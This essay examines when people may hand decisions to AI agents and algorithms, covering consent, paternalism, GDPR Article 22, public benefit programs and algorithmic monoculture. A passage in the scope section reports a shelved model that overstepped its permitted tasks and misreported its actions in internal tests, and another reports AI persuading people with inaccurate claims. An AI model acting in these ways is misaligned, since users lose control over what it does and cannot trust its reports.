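A person may be fully competent when she sets up an AI agent to handle her money and have dementia five years later. In traditional English and American law, a power of attorney lapses when the person who granted it can no longer make decisions, unless she arranged in advance for it to continue. Unless its developer builds in a similar rule, the agent will keep paying her bills, which she would probably want, but it may also keep donating to every charity that emails her. The developer could ask her at the start what should happen if she becomes confused, and whom the agent should then report to.

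To give informed consent, she needs to know which accounts the agent can use, what kinds of mistakes it makes, whether its maker earns commissions, and whether she could have it only make recommendations. She doesn't need to know how a neural network works. Burton and colleagues point out that there is rarely a human mediator between a user and a device, so there is usually nobody to notice if she has misunderstood. When the developer replaces the model that runs the agent, her information goes out of date, and the agent is no longer the one she agreed to. But if she were asked again after every update, she would soon learn to click "yes" without reading, as people do with cookie banners. It makes more sense to ask her again when the agent gains a new power, such as borrowing money.

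Withdrawing consent has to be about as easy as giving it. If a person can start an agent with one click but has to telephone an office to stop it, her continued use of it is weak evidence that she still agrees. She also needs an accurate record of what the agent has done, because otherwise she may not know she has a reason to stop it.

### Keeping to the scope

The widow has kept a second phone line because its voicemail greeting is in her late husband's voice. While looking for things to cancel, her agent finds that nobody has used the line for two years and cancels it, which saves her $15 a month.

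The agent did nothing she had forbidden, and a human assistant might have made the same mistake. But a human assistant would bring many unstated limits to the job. In *When Should Machines Make Decisions?* (Conn, 2017), the psychologist Joshua Greene asks of machines that can act in flexible, open-ended ways, "how do you delegate anything without delegating everything?" He points out that an employer who tells someone to solve a problem doesn't add that they mustn't murder anybody or spend all the company's money.

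An agent can also ignore limits that its user did set. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking back. In some tests it also failed to report accurately what it had done. A user of such a model could meet every condition for consent when she agreed, and the agent could still act without her consent. If its reports were wrong, she might not find out in time to withdraw.

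According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had also become better at finishing tasks instead of giving up early. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to balance keeping an agent within its permitted scope with letting it push through obstacles. These reports don't include how often the model overstepped, so we can't tell from them how much worse it was than the models people already use. But the difficulty Jain describes would exist even with a very obedient agent. The widow loses the phone line if her agent never asks, but an agent that asks about everything she didn't expressly mention saves her little work.

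One solution is to define the scope partly by what the agent can't do without asking. The widow might let it spend up to $200 on any bill but require it to ask before ending a contract. She would then answer a few questions a year, and the agent wouldn't have to guess why she kept a phone line she never used. This works only if she can foresee which kinds of action might matter to her, and if the agent, or the software around it, enforces the limits.

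### Agreeing after a persuasive conversation

People agree voluntarily when nobody has forced or tricked them into it and they could reasonably have refused. Persuasion doesn't necessarily make consent less voluntary. If the widow agrees to use the agent because her daughter gave her good reasons, her consent is better informed than it would have been without them. But an AI system may be able to persuade her just as easily with bad reasons.

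*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comparing AI systems with human persuaders. In one, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the policies themselves and had paid time to prepare. The debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with a chat about something neutral, and the AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

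The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Conversations with more checkable claims were more persuasive, and inaccurate claims were about as closely linked to persuasion as accurate ones. Participants were also very poor at telling when their partner was making things up.

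The AI systems changed what people did as well as what they said. In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for talking to a professional fundraiser.

No one in these experiments had to hand over a decision, and the participants had signed up for online surveys. We therefore can't tell from the results how many people a chatbot could talk into giving it a standing permission. The results are still a reason to distrust permissions given at the end of such a conversation, particularly if the chatbot's maker profits from them. A good test is whether the person would still agree after learning which of the chatbot's claims were false.

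The follow-up results matter even more for standing permissions. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later and found that the AI's effect on their attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect any effect on donations after about four and a half months. But a standing permission lasts until someone cancels it, so an agent may still be running a person's finances long after the conversation that persuaded her has lost most of its influence. A developer could guard against this by asking her again a month later, in neutral terms, and stopping the agent unless she renewed the permission. Some people would simply forget to renew, but if most people let the permission lapse, that would suggest that the sales talk had strongly influenced the original agreements.

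### When welfare and consent disagree

The welfare and consent criteria give the same result for many delegations. The table shows two cases where they do and two where they don't. The effect on the person includes any pleasure they take in making the decision.

| Case | Effect on the person | Person's answer | Welfare criterion | Consent criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A program would choose a woman's health insurance | Better off | Accepts | Machine should decide | Machine may decide |
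| A program would manage a retired bookkeeper's savings | Better off | Refuses | Machine should decide | Machine may not decide |
| An agent would trade shares with a young man's savings | Worse off | Accepts | Machine should not decide | Machine may decide |
| A program would pick a tenant's next flat | Worse off | Refuses | Machine should not decide | Machine may not decide |

The conflict is milder in the young man's case than in the bookkeeper's, because letting a machine decide can be permissible without being advisable. A friend could accept the consent criterion and still tell him that he was foolish to hand over the decision.

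Suppose the program would leave the bookkeeper better off by the equivalent of $3,000 a year. Signing him up anyway would be paternalism, which means interfering with a person's choices against their will for their own good. The best argument for it here is that much of the loss from staying out will fall on him at 85, when he can no longer earn money or reverse his decision. Ignoring his older self seems a little like ignoring another person. Sunstein calls the harm that people do to their future selves "internalities".

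But the older man is still the bookkeeper. He also has to live with the bookkeeper's choice of career and decision to retire at 62, and nobody thinks the bookkeeper needed permission for those. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that a person's own good is never a sufficient reason to compel him, partly because he usually knows and cares more about his own circumstances than anyone else does. A program with access to all the bookkeeper's accounts may weaken the argument from knowledge, but it doesn't answer the objection that overriding him treats a competent adult like a child.

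In practice, outsiders also can't easily tell who has refused by mistake. Suppose 100 people turn down the program. Sixty wrongly believe that it can withdraw their money, and would gain $400 a year each by using it. The other 40 have plans that the program has no information about, and would lose $300 each. Enrolling all 100 would produce a net gain of $12,000. If the firm instead explained that the program can't make withdrawals, and half of the 60 changed their minds, the gain would also be $12,000, and nobody would lose money or have to use a program they refused.

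The young man's case depends first on whether his consent is valid. Mill thought it right to seize a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there was no time to warn him, because the man doesn't want to fall in the river. Philosophers now call this soft paternalism, since it interferes only with choices that aren't fully informed or voluntary. If the young man believes the agent's advertisements and doesn't know that most of its users lose money, stopping him long enough to tell him is easy to justify.

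Suppose he knows this, has thought about it, and wants to go ahead. Stopping him would now be hard paternalism. Losing his savings would not by itself show that his consent was invalid. If a bad result were enough to show that, people could validly agree only to what is good for them, and the consent criterion would become the welfare criterion. Showing that a condition has failed takes separate evidence, such as his inability to explain what the agent will do.

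Valid consent still doesn't oblige anyone to supply the agent. If the young man consents, he can't object to a firm trading with his money, but a firm that declines to offer the product isn't controlling his life. A state ban interferes with him much more, because it stops him from dealing with any willing firm. A defender of the ban could reply that losing everything at 25, unlike losing a month's wages, may close off many of the choices that the objection to paternalism is supposed to protect.

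### Software that steers

Sunstein's *Choice Engines and Paternalistic AI* (2024) is about programs that do more than inform people but stop short of forbidding choices. Suppose a buyer is choosing between a petrol car for $25,000 that uses $2,400 of fuel a year and a hybrid for $27,000 that uses $1,800. The hybrid costs $2,000 more but saves her $4,800 on fuel over eight years, so she is $2,800 better off with it. Many buyers look at the price and give too little weight to fuel.

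A choice engine could show a car buyer the eight-year cost of each car, put the hybrid at the top of the list, or hide the petrol car unless she asks for it. Each step protects her more from a mistake but leaves her less free to choose. Showing the cost isn't paternalistic in any objectionable sense, since she gets more information and keeps all her options. Hiding the petrol car is harder to defend if she doesn't know it has been hidden, because she can't object.

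The buyer may not be making a mistake. If she plans to keep the car for only three years, the hybrid saves her $1,800 on fuel but still costs her $200 more overall, ignoring resale value. Sunstein held that consumers' different priorities are a reason to preserve a great deal of freedom of choice, even when people are prone to errors. He also warned that choice engines may have biases of their own, including unanticipated ones. A popular engine built on the false assumption that everyone keeps a car for eight years could mislead millions of buyers, while a salesman who assumed the same would mislead a few dozen.

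Personalised software answers one old objection to paternalism, that rules for everyone fit nobody very well. A car buyer can tell the software how long she will keep the car, but she can also tell it whether she wants to be steered. If she says yes, as many people might, steering her respects her consent, and there is much less to argue about.

### What a person would have agreed to

A surgeon who operates on an unconscious patient after a car crash usually relies on hypothetical consent, the idea that the patient would have agreed if she had been able to. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin made the main objection in the 1970s, writing about political theories based on imaginary contracts. He argued that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". In his example, a man would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, before he discovered that it was valuable, but that gives nobody the right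 to make him sell it for $100 later in the week.

If Dworkin is right, hypothetical consent doesn't count as permission. It can still be evidence of what a patient cares about, and a surgeon who can't ask her has to act on some evidence, since doing nothing might kill her. The same argument fails when the person can be asked, so it doesn't justify an agent exceeding its scope on the grounds that its user would surely have said yes.

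Hypothetical consent is also easy to abuse. If we ask what the bookkeeper would choose "if he were fully informed and thinking clearly", we can just assume he would want the program and count his actual refusal as agreement. The more the imagined bookkeeper differs from the real one, the more we are appealing to the real one's welfare rather than his consent.

Some researchers want to use AI to predict what patients would choose. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* is a study of AI proxies for advance care planning in which 15 people over 40 trained a language-model agent to speak for them. They then considered whether they would want doctors to try to restart their heart in five scenarios, ranging from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life with relatives arguing at the bedside. They agreed with the agent 86.7% of the time. The paper cites research showing that human proxies misrepresent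 a patient's wishes in about a third of cases.

These figures don't show that the agent is a better proxy than a husband or a daughter, because they come from different people in different situations. Five scenarios for 15 people make at most 75 decisions. The result also needs a baseline, since a program that predicted the most common answer to each scenario might have done nearly as well. The participants were well enough to say what they wanted, whereas a proxy has to speak for someone who is now very ill and may have changed. The strongest reason to continue the research is that six of the 15 couldn't name anyone they would trust as a proxy, so a stranger may have to decide for them.

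Whether a patient has consented to a program deciding for her depends on who appoints it. If she appoints it as her proxy while she is well, she has actually consented to that role, although each of its answers is still a prediction. If a hospital assigns her the same program without her ever having heard of it, she has not consented to it, however accurate it is. Participants in the study imagined several roles for the agent, including one in which a human must approve its decisions.

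Even an actual wish can be hard to interpret. Burton and colleagues describe a hypothetical heart patient, Joe, who has early dementia and an implanted defibrillator that can restart his heart. His doctor explains that restarting it would be very painful and would probably have to happen repeatedly. Joe asks to have the device turned off at his next visit, but changes his mind at home. Some years earlier, he had also declined resuscitation. A program trained on his earlier statements might correctly predict what he would have wanted before his illness, but that doesn't tell us whether those earlier wishes should override his present wish to keep the device on. A wrong prediction could cause him pain he would rather have avoided, or let him die when he wanted to live. While Joe can still say what he wants, a prediction is a poor reason to risk either outcome.

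### Raz's test

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz proposed a different basis for authority. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argued that someone normally has authority over a person if she would do better at what she already has reason to do by following their directions than by relying on her own judgement. For example, a patient has reason to take a dose that will cure her without harming her. If she does better at this by following her doctor than by working out the dose herself, the doctor meets this test. Raz later added that the test applies only where getting the decision right matters more than making it oneself.

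The test differs from the welfare criterion because people have reasons that don't concern their own welfare. A driver has reason not to hit cyclists, even if avoiding them doesn't improve his life. The test also differs from the consent criterion, because someone can have authority over a person who never agreed to it.

Raz wrote about the authority of people and institutions, but the comparison could also apply to a machine. It has to be made separately for each person and each kind of decision. A program that checks prescriptions for dangerous combinations might pass the test when a newly qualified doctor uses it, but fail when the user is an experienced pharmacologist who does better alone. Waymo's safety record is reasonable evidence that its cars pass the test for ordinary city driving, since passengers mostly have reason to arrive without anyone getting hurt, and most people don't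 need to steer for themselves. An insurance program that takes commissions could fail even if it has data on every plan on the market, because its choices would be based on its maker's reasons instead of the customer's.

Raz also held that a person should let an authority's direction replace her own weighing of the reasons, rather than treat it as one more reason to weigh. He might be correct, even though this sounds servile. The supervisor who corrected 20 of a machine's errors also spoiled 38 of its right decisions, so relying on her own judgement led to 18 more errors than deferring to the machine would have.

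She doesn't have to follow the machine when it is clearly wrong, however. Raz distinguished clear mistakes from great ones, using the example of a long sum. If exactly one of the numbers has a fraction and the total is a whole number, the total is clearly wrong, though perhaps only slightly. A total that is wrong by thousands may look fine until someone redoes the sum. A nurse could therefore reject a program's order for a drug to which the patient has a recorded allergy, because she can see that mistake at a glance, without recalculating every dose. Rejecting clear mistakes wouldn't protect her patients from serious ones that look normal, so somebody would still have to test the program separately.

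A machine is much less likely to pass when the decision is whom to marry or what work to do. Scanlon's reasons for valuing choice suggest that making such decisions oneself matters a lot. It is also hard to show that a program would get them right, because there is no equivalent of a crash rate for the marriages it arranged.

The philosopher Stephen Darwall has objected that a person doesn't gain a right to be obeyed just because others would do well to follow her. An excellent financial adviser may be right that the bookkeeper would do better by following her instructions, but he doesn't wrong her if he ignores them. Similarly, if a program passes Raz's test for managing his savings, he has good reason to accept it, but that doesn't seem to give anyone else the right to sign him up. So the test is more useful to people deciding whether to delegate their own decisions than to anyone who wants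 to delegate for them.

### Consent in data-protection law

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as the refusal of a loan. An organisation may still automate such a decision if the person explicitly consents, if automating it is necessary for a contract with the person, or if EU or national law authorises it.

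The GDPR's conditions for consent resemble those in medical ethics. People must give it freely and for something specific, know what they are agreeing to, and be able to withdraw it as easily as they gave it. Even someone who has explicitly agreed to an automated decision can ask for a human to intervene, give her point of view and contest the result.

Consent offers little protection to people who can't afford to refuse. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) discusses Uber drivers who used their right to see their personal data in a case about automated deactivation, which shuts a driver out of the app. If a driver would lose his income by refusing automated decisions, his agreement to them means very little. He may gain more from a right to find out how the company reached its decision.

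Britain now relies less on consent. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22, so organisations can automate most significant decisions without meeting one of the three exceptions. They still need a lawful ground for using the data, and they must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Stricter rules remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. For most loan applicants, the protection now comes after the machine has decided, not before. Many people no longer have to click "I agree", but the protection helps only those who notice that something has gone wrong and have time to complain.

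The Act counts a decision as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved in it. That should make it harder for a firm to avoid the rules by hiring someone to click "accept", the problem Wagner described. Regulators and courts will still have to decide how much involvement is meaningful.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The new text would list the conditions under which organisations may automate a decision, instead of starting from a person's right not to be subject to one. It would also let them treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the decision. A bank with enough staff to read every loan application could still argue that its contracts required a machine to do it. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data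 governance*, objects that automation could become lawful simply because a firm's business model depends on it. She works for European Digital Rights (EDRi), which campaigns against weakening the GDPR. Her objection is persuasive because a customer who needs a loan has not meaningfully chosen automation if every bank has designed its service this way.

The member states may not accept the change. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early compromise text in the Council of the EU, where their governments negotiate, appeared to drop it. The Council's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced an agreed position on 21 October. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* describes how that position would affect the definition of personal data, AI training and cookies, but doesn't mention Article 22. The governments can't negotiate a final text with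 the European Parliament until Parliament has agreed its own position. Turki reports that Parliament was still discussing the proposal in mid-November 2026, so the original Article 22 remains in force.

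## Who may decide for people who have not agreed?

Someone who needs a loan can at least decide not to apply, but a defendant can't decline a bail hearing, and a patient in an emergency room doesn't choose the software that sets her place in the queue. If machines needed valid agreement from everyone affected, a city could hardly automate its traffic lights, since some driver would always object. But ignoring agreement altogether would let a public office impose any program it liked on people who have nowhere else to go.

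Economists and political philosophers have long argued about when it is right to impose a change on people who may not want it. Four of their tests apply to delegation:

- Unanimous consent: everyone affected must agree to the change.
- Pareto improvement: someone must gain and no one may lose.
- Kaldor-Hicks, named after the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks: those who gain must gain enough to be able to compensate those who lose, whether or not they actually do so.
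- Public authorisation: the community must have approved the change through a fair public procedure.

### One benefits office

Suppose an office that pays benefits to 1,000 people lets a program decide every claim. The 900 claimants with steady incomes get their money sooner, and each gains 2 units of welfare. The other 100 do casual work, and each loses 5 units because the program often stops their payments by mistake. The gains come to 1,800 units and the losses to 500, so total welfare rises by 1,300.

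| Test | No compensation | Losers fully compensated |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous consent | Fails if any claimant refuses | Passes only if all 1,000 accept |
| Pareto improvement | Fails | Passes |
| Kaldor-Hicks | Passes | Passes |
| Public authorisation | Depends on the procedure | Depends on the procedure |

The casual workers would presumably refuse, so unanimity and the Pareto test both rule out the program. The two tests can give different results, though. If the program made everyone better off but one claimant refused because she distrusted computers, it would pass the Pareto test but fail the unanimity test.

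Both tests also favor whatever is already in place. Suppose the program had been running for years and the office wanted to bring back its staff. The 900 would lose 2 units each, so that change would fail both tests too. Anyone who relies on these tests therefore has to explain why the existing arrangement deserves protection.

The program easily passes the Kaldor-Hicks test because the other claimants could compensate the casual workers for their losses. But the test doesn't require them to do so, and the casual workers may get nothing, even if they can't pay their rent.

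The best defence of the test is that gains and losses may even out over many changes. Suppose the office makes ten changes of this size, and a random 10% of claimants lose each time. Each claimant can expect to gain 13 units overall, and only about 7% end up worse off. All 1,000 might sensibly agree to such a policy in advance. But if the casual workers lose every time, each of them is 50 units worse off after ten changes. Software makes this pattern likely, because a program that misreads irregular earnings will keep misreading them until someone fixes it.

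### Paying the losers

Full compensation would take about 0.56 units from each of the 900, leaving each with a gain of about 1.44. Nobody would then be worse off, so the change would be a Pareto improvement. It might still fail the unanimity test, because any claimant could refuse to sign unless she got a large share of the 1,300 units of net gain.

The office also has to find the people who lost. If it could easily tell which payments the program had wrongly stopped, it could restart them. If it can't tell and gives 5 units to all 1,000 claimants, it spends 5,000 units to secure gains of 1,800. It could ask people to apply for compensation, but those who struggle with forms might never get any.

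Compensation can also come very late. In its "Robodebt" scheme, the Australian government used software to calculate what welfare recipients supposedly owed, often by spreading a year's income evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose a man earned $26,000 in six months, lost his job, and correctly claimed benefits for the next six. Averaging would give him an income of $1,000 every fortnight, as if he had been working while he claimed. The government stopped relying on these averages in 2019, after demanding money from hundreds of thousands of people. It later refunded the unlawful debts, and in September 2025 agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation. A refund doesn't undo months of hardship for someone who skipped meals in 2017 to pay a false debt.

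### If the losers are already the worst off

Suppose the 100 casual workers were already the poorest claimants. The program still fails the unanimity and Pareto tests and still passes Kaldor-Hicks, because none of these tests depends on how well off people were to begin with. Someone who thinks the welfare of the worst off matters more has to give these workers' losses extra weight. The workers lose 500 units in total and the others gain 1,800, so the program does more harm than good if each unit lost counts for more than 3.6 times as much as each unit gained.

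Measuring gains and losses in money can push the answer the other way. A claimant with $40 left at the end of the month can't offer more than $40 to avoid a loss, however much the loss would hurt her. A richer claimant might pay $100 to avoid a minor nuisance. If the office goes by what people would pay, the program may pass the Kaldor-Hicks test mainly because the losers are poor.

### Approval by a public procedure

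If the office held a vote, the program might win by 900 to 100. A simple majority is a weak test, since it would permit almost anything that benefits most people. A fair procedure would also have to give the casual workers protections such as advance notice of how the program treats irregular earnings, a hearing before officials who must answer their objections, and a way to appeal. They might still lose, but they would have less reason to complain that others had imposed the program on them.

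In *From Erewhon to AlphaGo*, the legal scholar Roger Brownsword proposes that each society grant smart machines a "social licence" by debating the terms on which it will accept them. Whatever the society agrees, he argues, regulators must protect the conditions that people need in order to live, to make and pursue their own plans, and to develop as moral agents. These limits are very general. For example, wrongly stopping a poor family's payments may damage its ability to plan anything, but someone still has to decide whether the damage is serious enough to breach the limits.

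Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, proposes more specifically that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using it, show evidence that any human oversight it promises will work, and get public approval. In the benefits office, this would reveal the casual workers' problem before they missed a payment, if the office had tested the program on people like them.

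The public can also turn down a better machine. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the legal scholar Aziz Huq (2020) recounts that Flint, Michigan, had a program that was very good at finding defective water pipes. In 2018, under pressure from residents, the city went back to a human method that found far fewer. Although pressure is not the same as a fair procedure, a fair procedure could have had the same result. Even then, a family whose defective pipe stayed in the ground could reasonably say that public approval isn't all that matters.

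### The threat of algocracy

In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher (2016) bases an argument against government by algorithm on the idea that a procedure can hardly be fair to people who can't follow it. He uses "algocracy" to mean a system in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions, and so structure and limit what people can do within it. Officials may still sign every letter in such a system, so the term doesn't imply that machines have seized power.

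Danaher distinguishes the worry that governments collect data in secret, which concerns privacy, from his own worry about opacity. Even if a government hides nothing, its program may work in ways that people can't understand. He argues that:

1. Legitimate public decision-making must allow people to take part in it and understand it.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms limits how far people can do either.
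3. So this reliance threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher models his argument on the philosopher David Estlund's case against epistocracy, or rule by those who know best. Even if experts would make better laws, Estlund denies that this alone gives them the right to rule, because the people who have to obey are owed reasons they can understand. Danaher thinks the same objection applies to a program that makes better decisions.

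Danaher thinks legitimacy depends on both results and procedure. If only results mattered, officials could treat witnesses cruelly whenever that made the evidence more accurate. If only procedure mattered, a respectful procedure would be legitimate however badly things turned out. On this view, a large enough improvement in results might sometimes justify a loss of understanding.

He doesn't expect citizens to read computer code either. But if a program selects a woman for a tax audit, she must be able to examine the factors it uses, not just be told that it selects people who are likely to evade tax. Danaher sees three obstacles to this. Firms and agencies keep their programs secret, even programmers often can't explain what a machine-learning system has learned, and each program works together with many others.

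Human review may not help much. Few citizens or judges could assess a complicated program, so most would have to trust specialists. Danaher fears that this would replace rule by algorithms with rule by experts. He also doubts that governments should give up algorithms, which can catch tax evaders whom an understaffed agency would miss and might be less biased than officials. His conclusion is fairly pessimistic.

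One reply is that people don't understand human government very well either. Few claimants know all the benefit rules, and an official may not know why he believed one applicant and doubted another. Danaher accepts that people already defer to experts, but sees this as a compromise we should try to reduce. That seems right, but it makes opacity a matter of degree, and a simple program might be easier to follow than a thousand officials using their discretion.

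Another reply is that opacity is bad mainly because of its consequences. A claimant who can't find out why her payments stopped can't show that the program made a mistake. If the office tested the program thoroughly and corrected errors within a day, she would have much less cause for complaint. Robodebt gives some support to both sides. Its formula was easy to understand, and it still did enormous harm. But because the formula was simple, critics could compare its averages with people's payslips and explain what was wrong. The same mistake would have been harder to find in an opaque program.

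### A human decision or a better machine?

Huq argues against a right to have a human, rather than a machine, make important decisions about you, at least when the state is deciding. Many people support such a right, and Article 22 of the GDPR is its best-known legal version. Huq begins with a case that seems to support it. An automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, and she was refused federal housing assistance. No one discovered the mistake until one conscientious person looked into her case.

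Huq points out that people design every program and choose its data, so almost every machine decision already involves people. A right to a human decision is therefore meaningful only if it requires human judgement after the program has classified a particular person. He considers whether this would make decisions more accurate, give people a voice, ensure that the state acts on reasons, or benefit society as a whole, and concludes that none of these justifies a general right.

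His strongest argument is that a human reviewer may add more errors than she removes. She might rescue Catherine Taylor but also believe false stories from people whom the program had rightly refused, like the supervisor who corrected 20 of a machine's errors but changed 38 of its right decisions to wrong ones. The result may be worse if some people are more likely to appeal than others. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* gives a hypothetical case in which most of the parents who appeal against their children's low grades are wealthy, and human examiners wrongly raise those grades.

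The seriousness of the errors also matters, as in the supervisor's case. Appeals may be worth having if a wrong refusal would make a family lose its home and a wrong approval would cost taxpayers only a few hundred dollars. The balance might be different in a bail case, where wrongly reversing a decision could lead to a violent crime.

Huq also questions whether human decisions show people more respect. A claimant may find it humiliating to describe her failings to a powerful stranger who might dislike her, and may prefer an impersonal program. This is plausible for some claimants, but others will feel that nobody listened to them.

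Huq proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision in place of a right to a human one. The program would have to use sound data, perform well, and respect due process, privacy and equality. Courts and regulators would examine the whole program, which could help everyone it misjudges, not only those who appeal. He would not use machines where there is nothing suitable to predict or where the decision calls for a moral judgement. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024) supports his approach and suggests that people who now prefer human decisions may eventually demand machine ones.

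The main weakness of this proposal is that a good program can still be wrong about a particular person. Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue in *The Right to Contest AI* that individuals need a right to contest AI decisions, in addition to rules for whole systems. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) would judge data-driven rules partly by how far they take account of the individual, how uncertain they are and how much harm they could do. The casual workers at the benefits office are an example of people who don't fit the rule. Solove and Matsumi (2023) add in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations, so the faults of human judges don't show that machines would do better.

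An office could combine the two approaches. If 60 of the 100 casual workers appeal and describe the same problem, the people who test the program can use those appeals to find the fault. The office could then fix the program for everyone, including the 40 who didn't appeal. Someone would have to read the appeals, but a person wouldn't have to decide every claim.

A current American trial is a test case for these ideas. Medicare, the public health insurance scheme mainly for people over 65, began the trial, called WISeR, in six states in January 2026. Private companies use AI and clinical staff to check whether certain treatments, such as keyhole surgery for knee arthritis, are justified before Medicare pays for them. Traditional Medicare had rarely required such checks. Patients didn't choose the software, and Congress didn't vote on the trial, although in 2010 it had given Medicare general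 power to test new ways of paying for care.

The trial almost certainly fails the unanimity and Pareto tests, since some patients will probably wait longer for treatment they need. It could pass Kaldor-Hicks if it prevents enough useless operations, which cost money and can hurt patients. A licensed clinician must make the final decision to refuse, so patients formally get a human decision. But the companies earn a share of the money they save Medicare, which gives them a reason to refuse too many treatments. A clinician's signature doesn't show whether a refusal was right, so Medicare has to check how many of the refused patients needed the treatment.

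### When everyone uses the same program

Someone turned down by one employer can usually apply to another, but if both use the same program, the second application may be pointless. Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with farms that all plant the same crop and can lose everything to one disease.

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that sharing a program can harm the employers too, even if nothing unusual happens and the program is more accurate than the people it replaces. In a simplified example, two employers each want to hire one person, and one applicant would be worth 100 more to either of them than anyone else. Each employer's human screener has a 60% chance of spotting her, independently of the other. A program has an 80% chance, but gives both employers the same answer. An employer that misses her hires someone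 else, and if both spot her, each has an equal chance of hiring her.

| Employer 1 uses | Employer 2 uses | Employer 1's average gain | Employer 2's average gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screener | Screener | 42 | 42 | 84 |
| Program | Screener | 56 | 36 | 92 |
| Screener | Program | 36 | 56 | 92 |
| Program | Program | 40 | 40 | 80 |

With two screeners, the chance that at least one spots her is 1 − 0.4² = 84%, so each employer gains 42 on average. If only Employer 1 uses the program, it hires her whenever it alone spots her (0.8 × 0.4 = 32%) and half the time when both employers do (0.8 × 0.6 ÷ 2 = 24%), so it gains 56 on average.

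Each employer does better with the program, whatever the other does. It gets 56 instead of 42 if the other keeps its screener, and 40 instead of 36 if the other adopts the program. So both adopt it, and each ends up with 40 instead of the 42 it would get if both kept their screeners. The program makes fewer mistakes than either screener, but when it misses the outstanding applicant, both employers miss her.

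In Kleinberg and Raghavan's paper, as in this example, "social welfare" means the total value that employers get from the people they hire. It doesn't include the effect on applicants. Two people get jobs either way, but the best applicant's chance of getting one falls from 84% to 80%.

The loss to employers may be small. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples it is about 4%, and in another, with three firms, each firm's average falls only from 0.552 to 0.551. With some patterns of error, sharing a program makes no difference. A good enough program also removes the problem. In the example above, the employers would be better off sharing a program if it spotted the outstanding applicant more than 84% of the time.

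Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) show in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that the damage is limited. In a more general version of the model, employers who each choose their own source of advice together get at least half of the best possible total, provided that each source is, roughly speaking, more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than incorrectly. Half is not very reassuring, but it is the worst case, and the employers in the example get 80 out of a possible 92. The guarantee weakens if the advice is systematically wrong about some candidates, for example if a program underrates everyone from a particular group.

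*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) offers some evidence from real hiring. It followed the same applicants across several employers that used models from one supplier, pymetrics. Among those who applied for ten positions, 4% were rejected for all ten. The paper finds that its data differ systematically from what independent decisions would produce. The 4% figure alone doesn't prove much, since ten independent employers that each rejected 72% of applicants would also reject about 4% of people every time.

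Buying models from different suppliers may not prevent employers from sharing the same biases. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) links such shared biases to unequal rates of exclusion in hiring. It cites an earlier study in which employers varied greatly in how much they discriminated against Black applicants. An applicant rejected by a biased employer can then apply to a less biased one, but that won't work if all employers share the same bias.

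Regulators enforcing a right to a well-calibrated decision would miss this problem if they tested each employer's program separately, because each would look better than a human screener. In the example, the total would rise from 80 to 92 if one employer went back to its human screener. That employer would lose 4 and the other would gain 16, so the change would pass the Kaldor-Hicks test, and it would be a Pareto improvement if the second employer paid the first 4. But neither employer has a reason to go first, and thousands of employers would find it very hard to arrange such payments privately. A public authority could require some variety in screening instead, though it would have to explain to some applicants why a less accurate screener was judging them.

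## Are there decisions people should keep even if machines make them better?

A public authority that made employers vary their screening would keep some less accurate screeners, but only because the employers would do better overall. A reserved decision is one that people should keep even if a machine would make it better, so defending one requires a reason other than better results.

### Weizenbaum's judge and psychiatrist

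In the 1960s, the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. He was alarmed that users confided in it and that some psychiatrists thought such programs could treat patients. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that people ought not to give computers the work of judges or psychiatrists. He accepted that a computer might sometimes reach the correct decision, but only "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". He compared computers to people judging a culture that isn't their own.

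Moor replied that this confuses a lack of information with a lack of competence, since an informed outsider can be competent. A visiting physician may understand a remote community's illnesses better than anyone who lives there, and a computer that has never had an infection may be very good at treating one. Moor also asked what Weizenbaum meant by "bases". If he meant the computer's internal workings, these matter only if they make its decisions unreliable. If he meant the reasons it could give, he hadn't shown that they must be bad.

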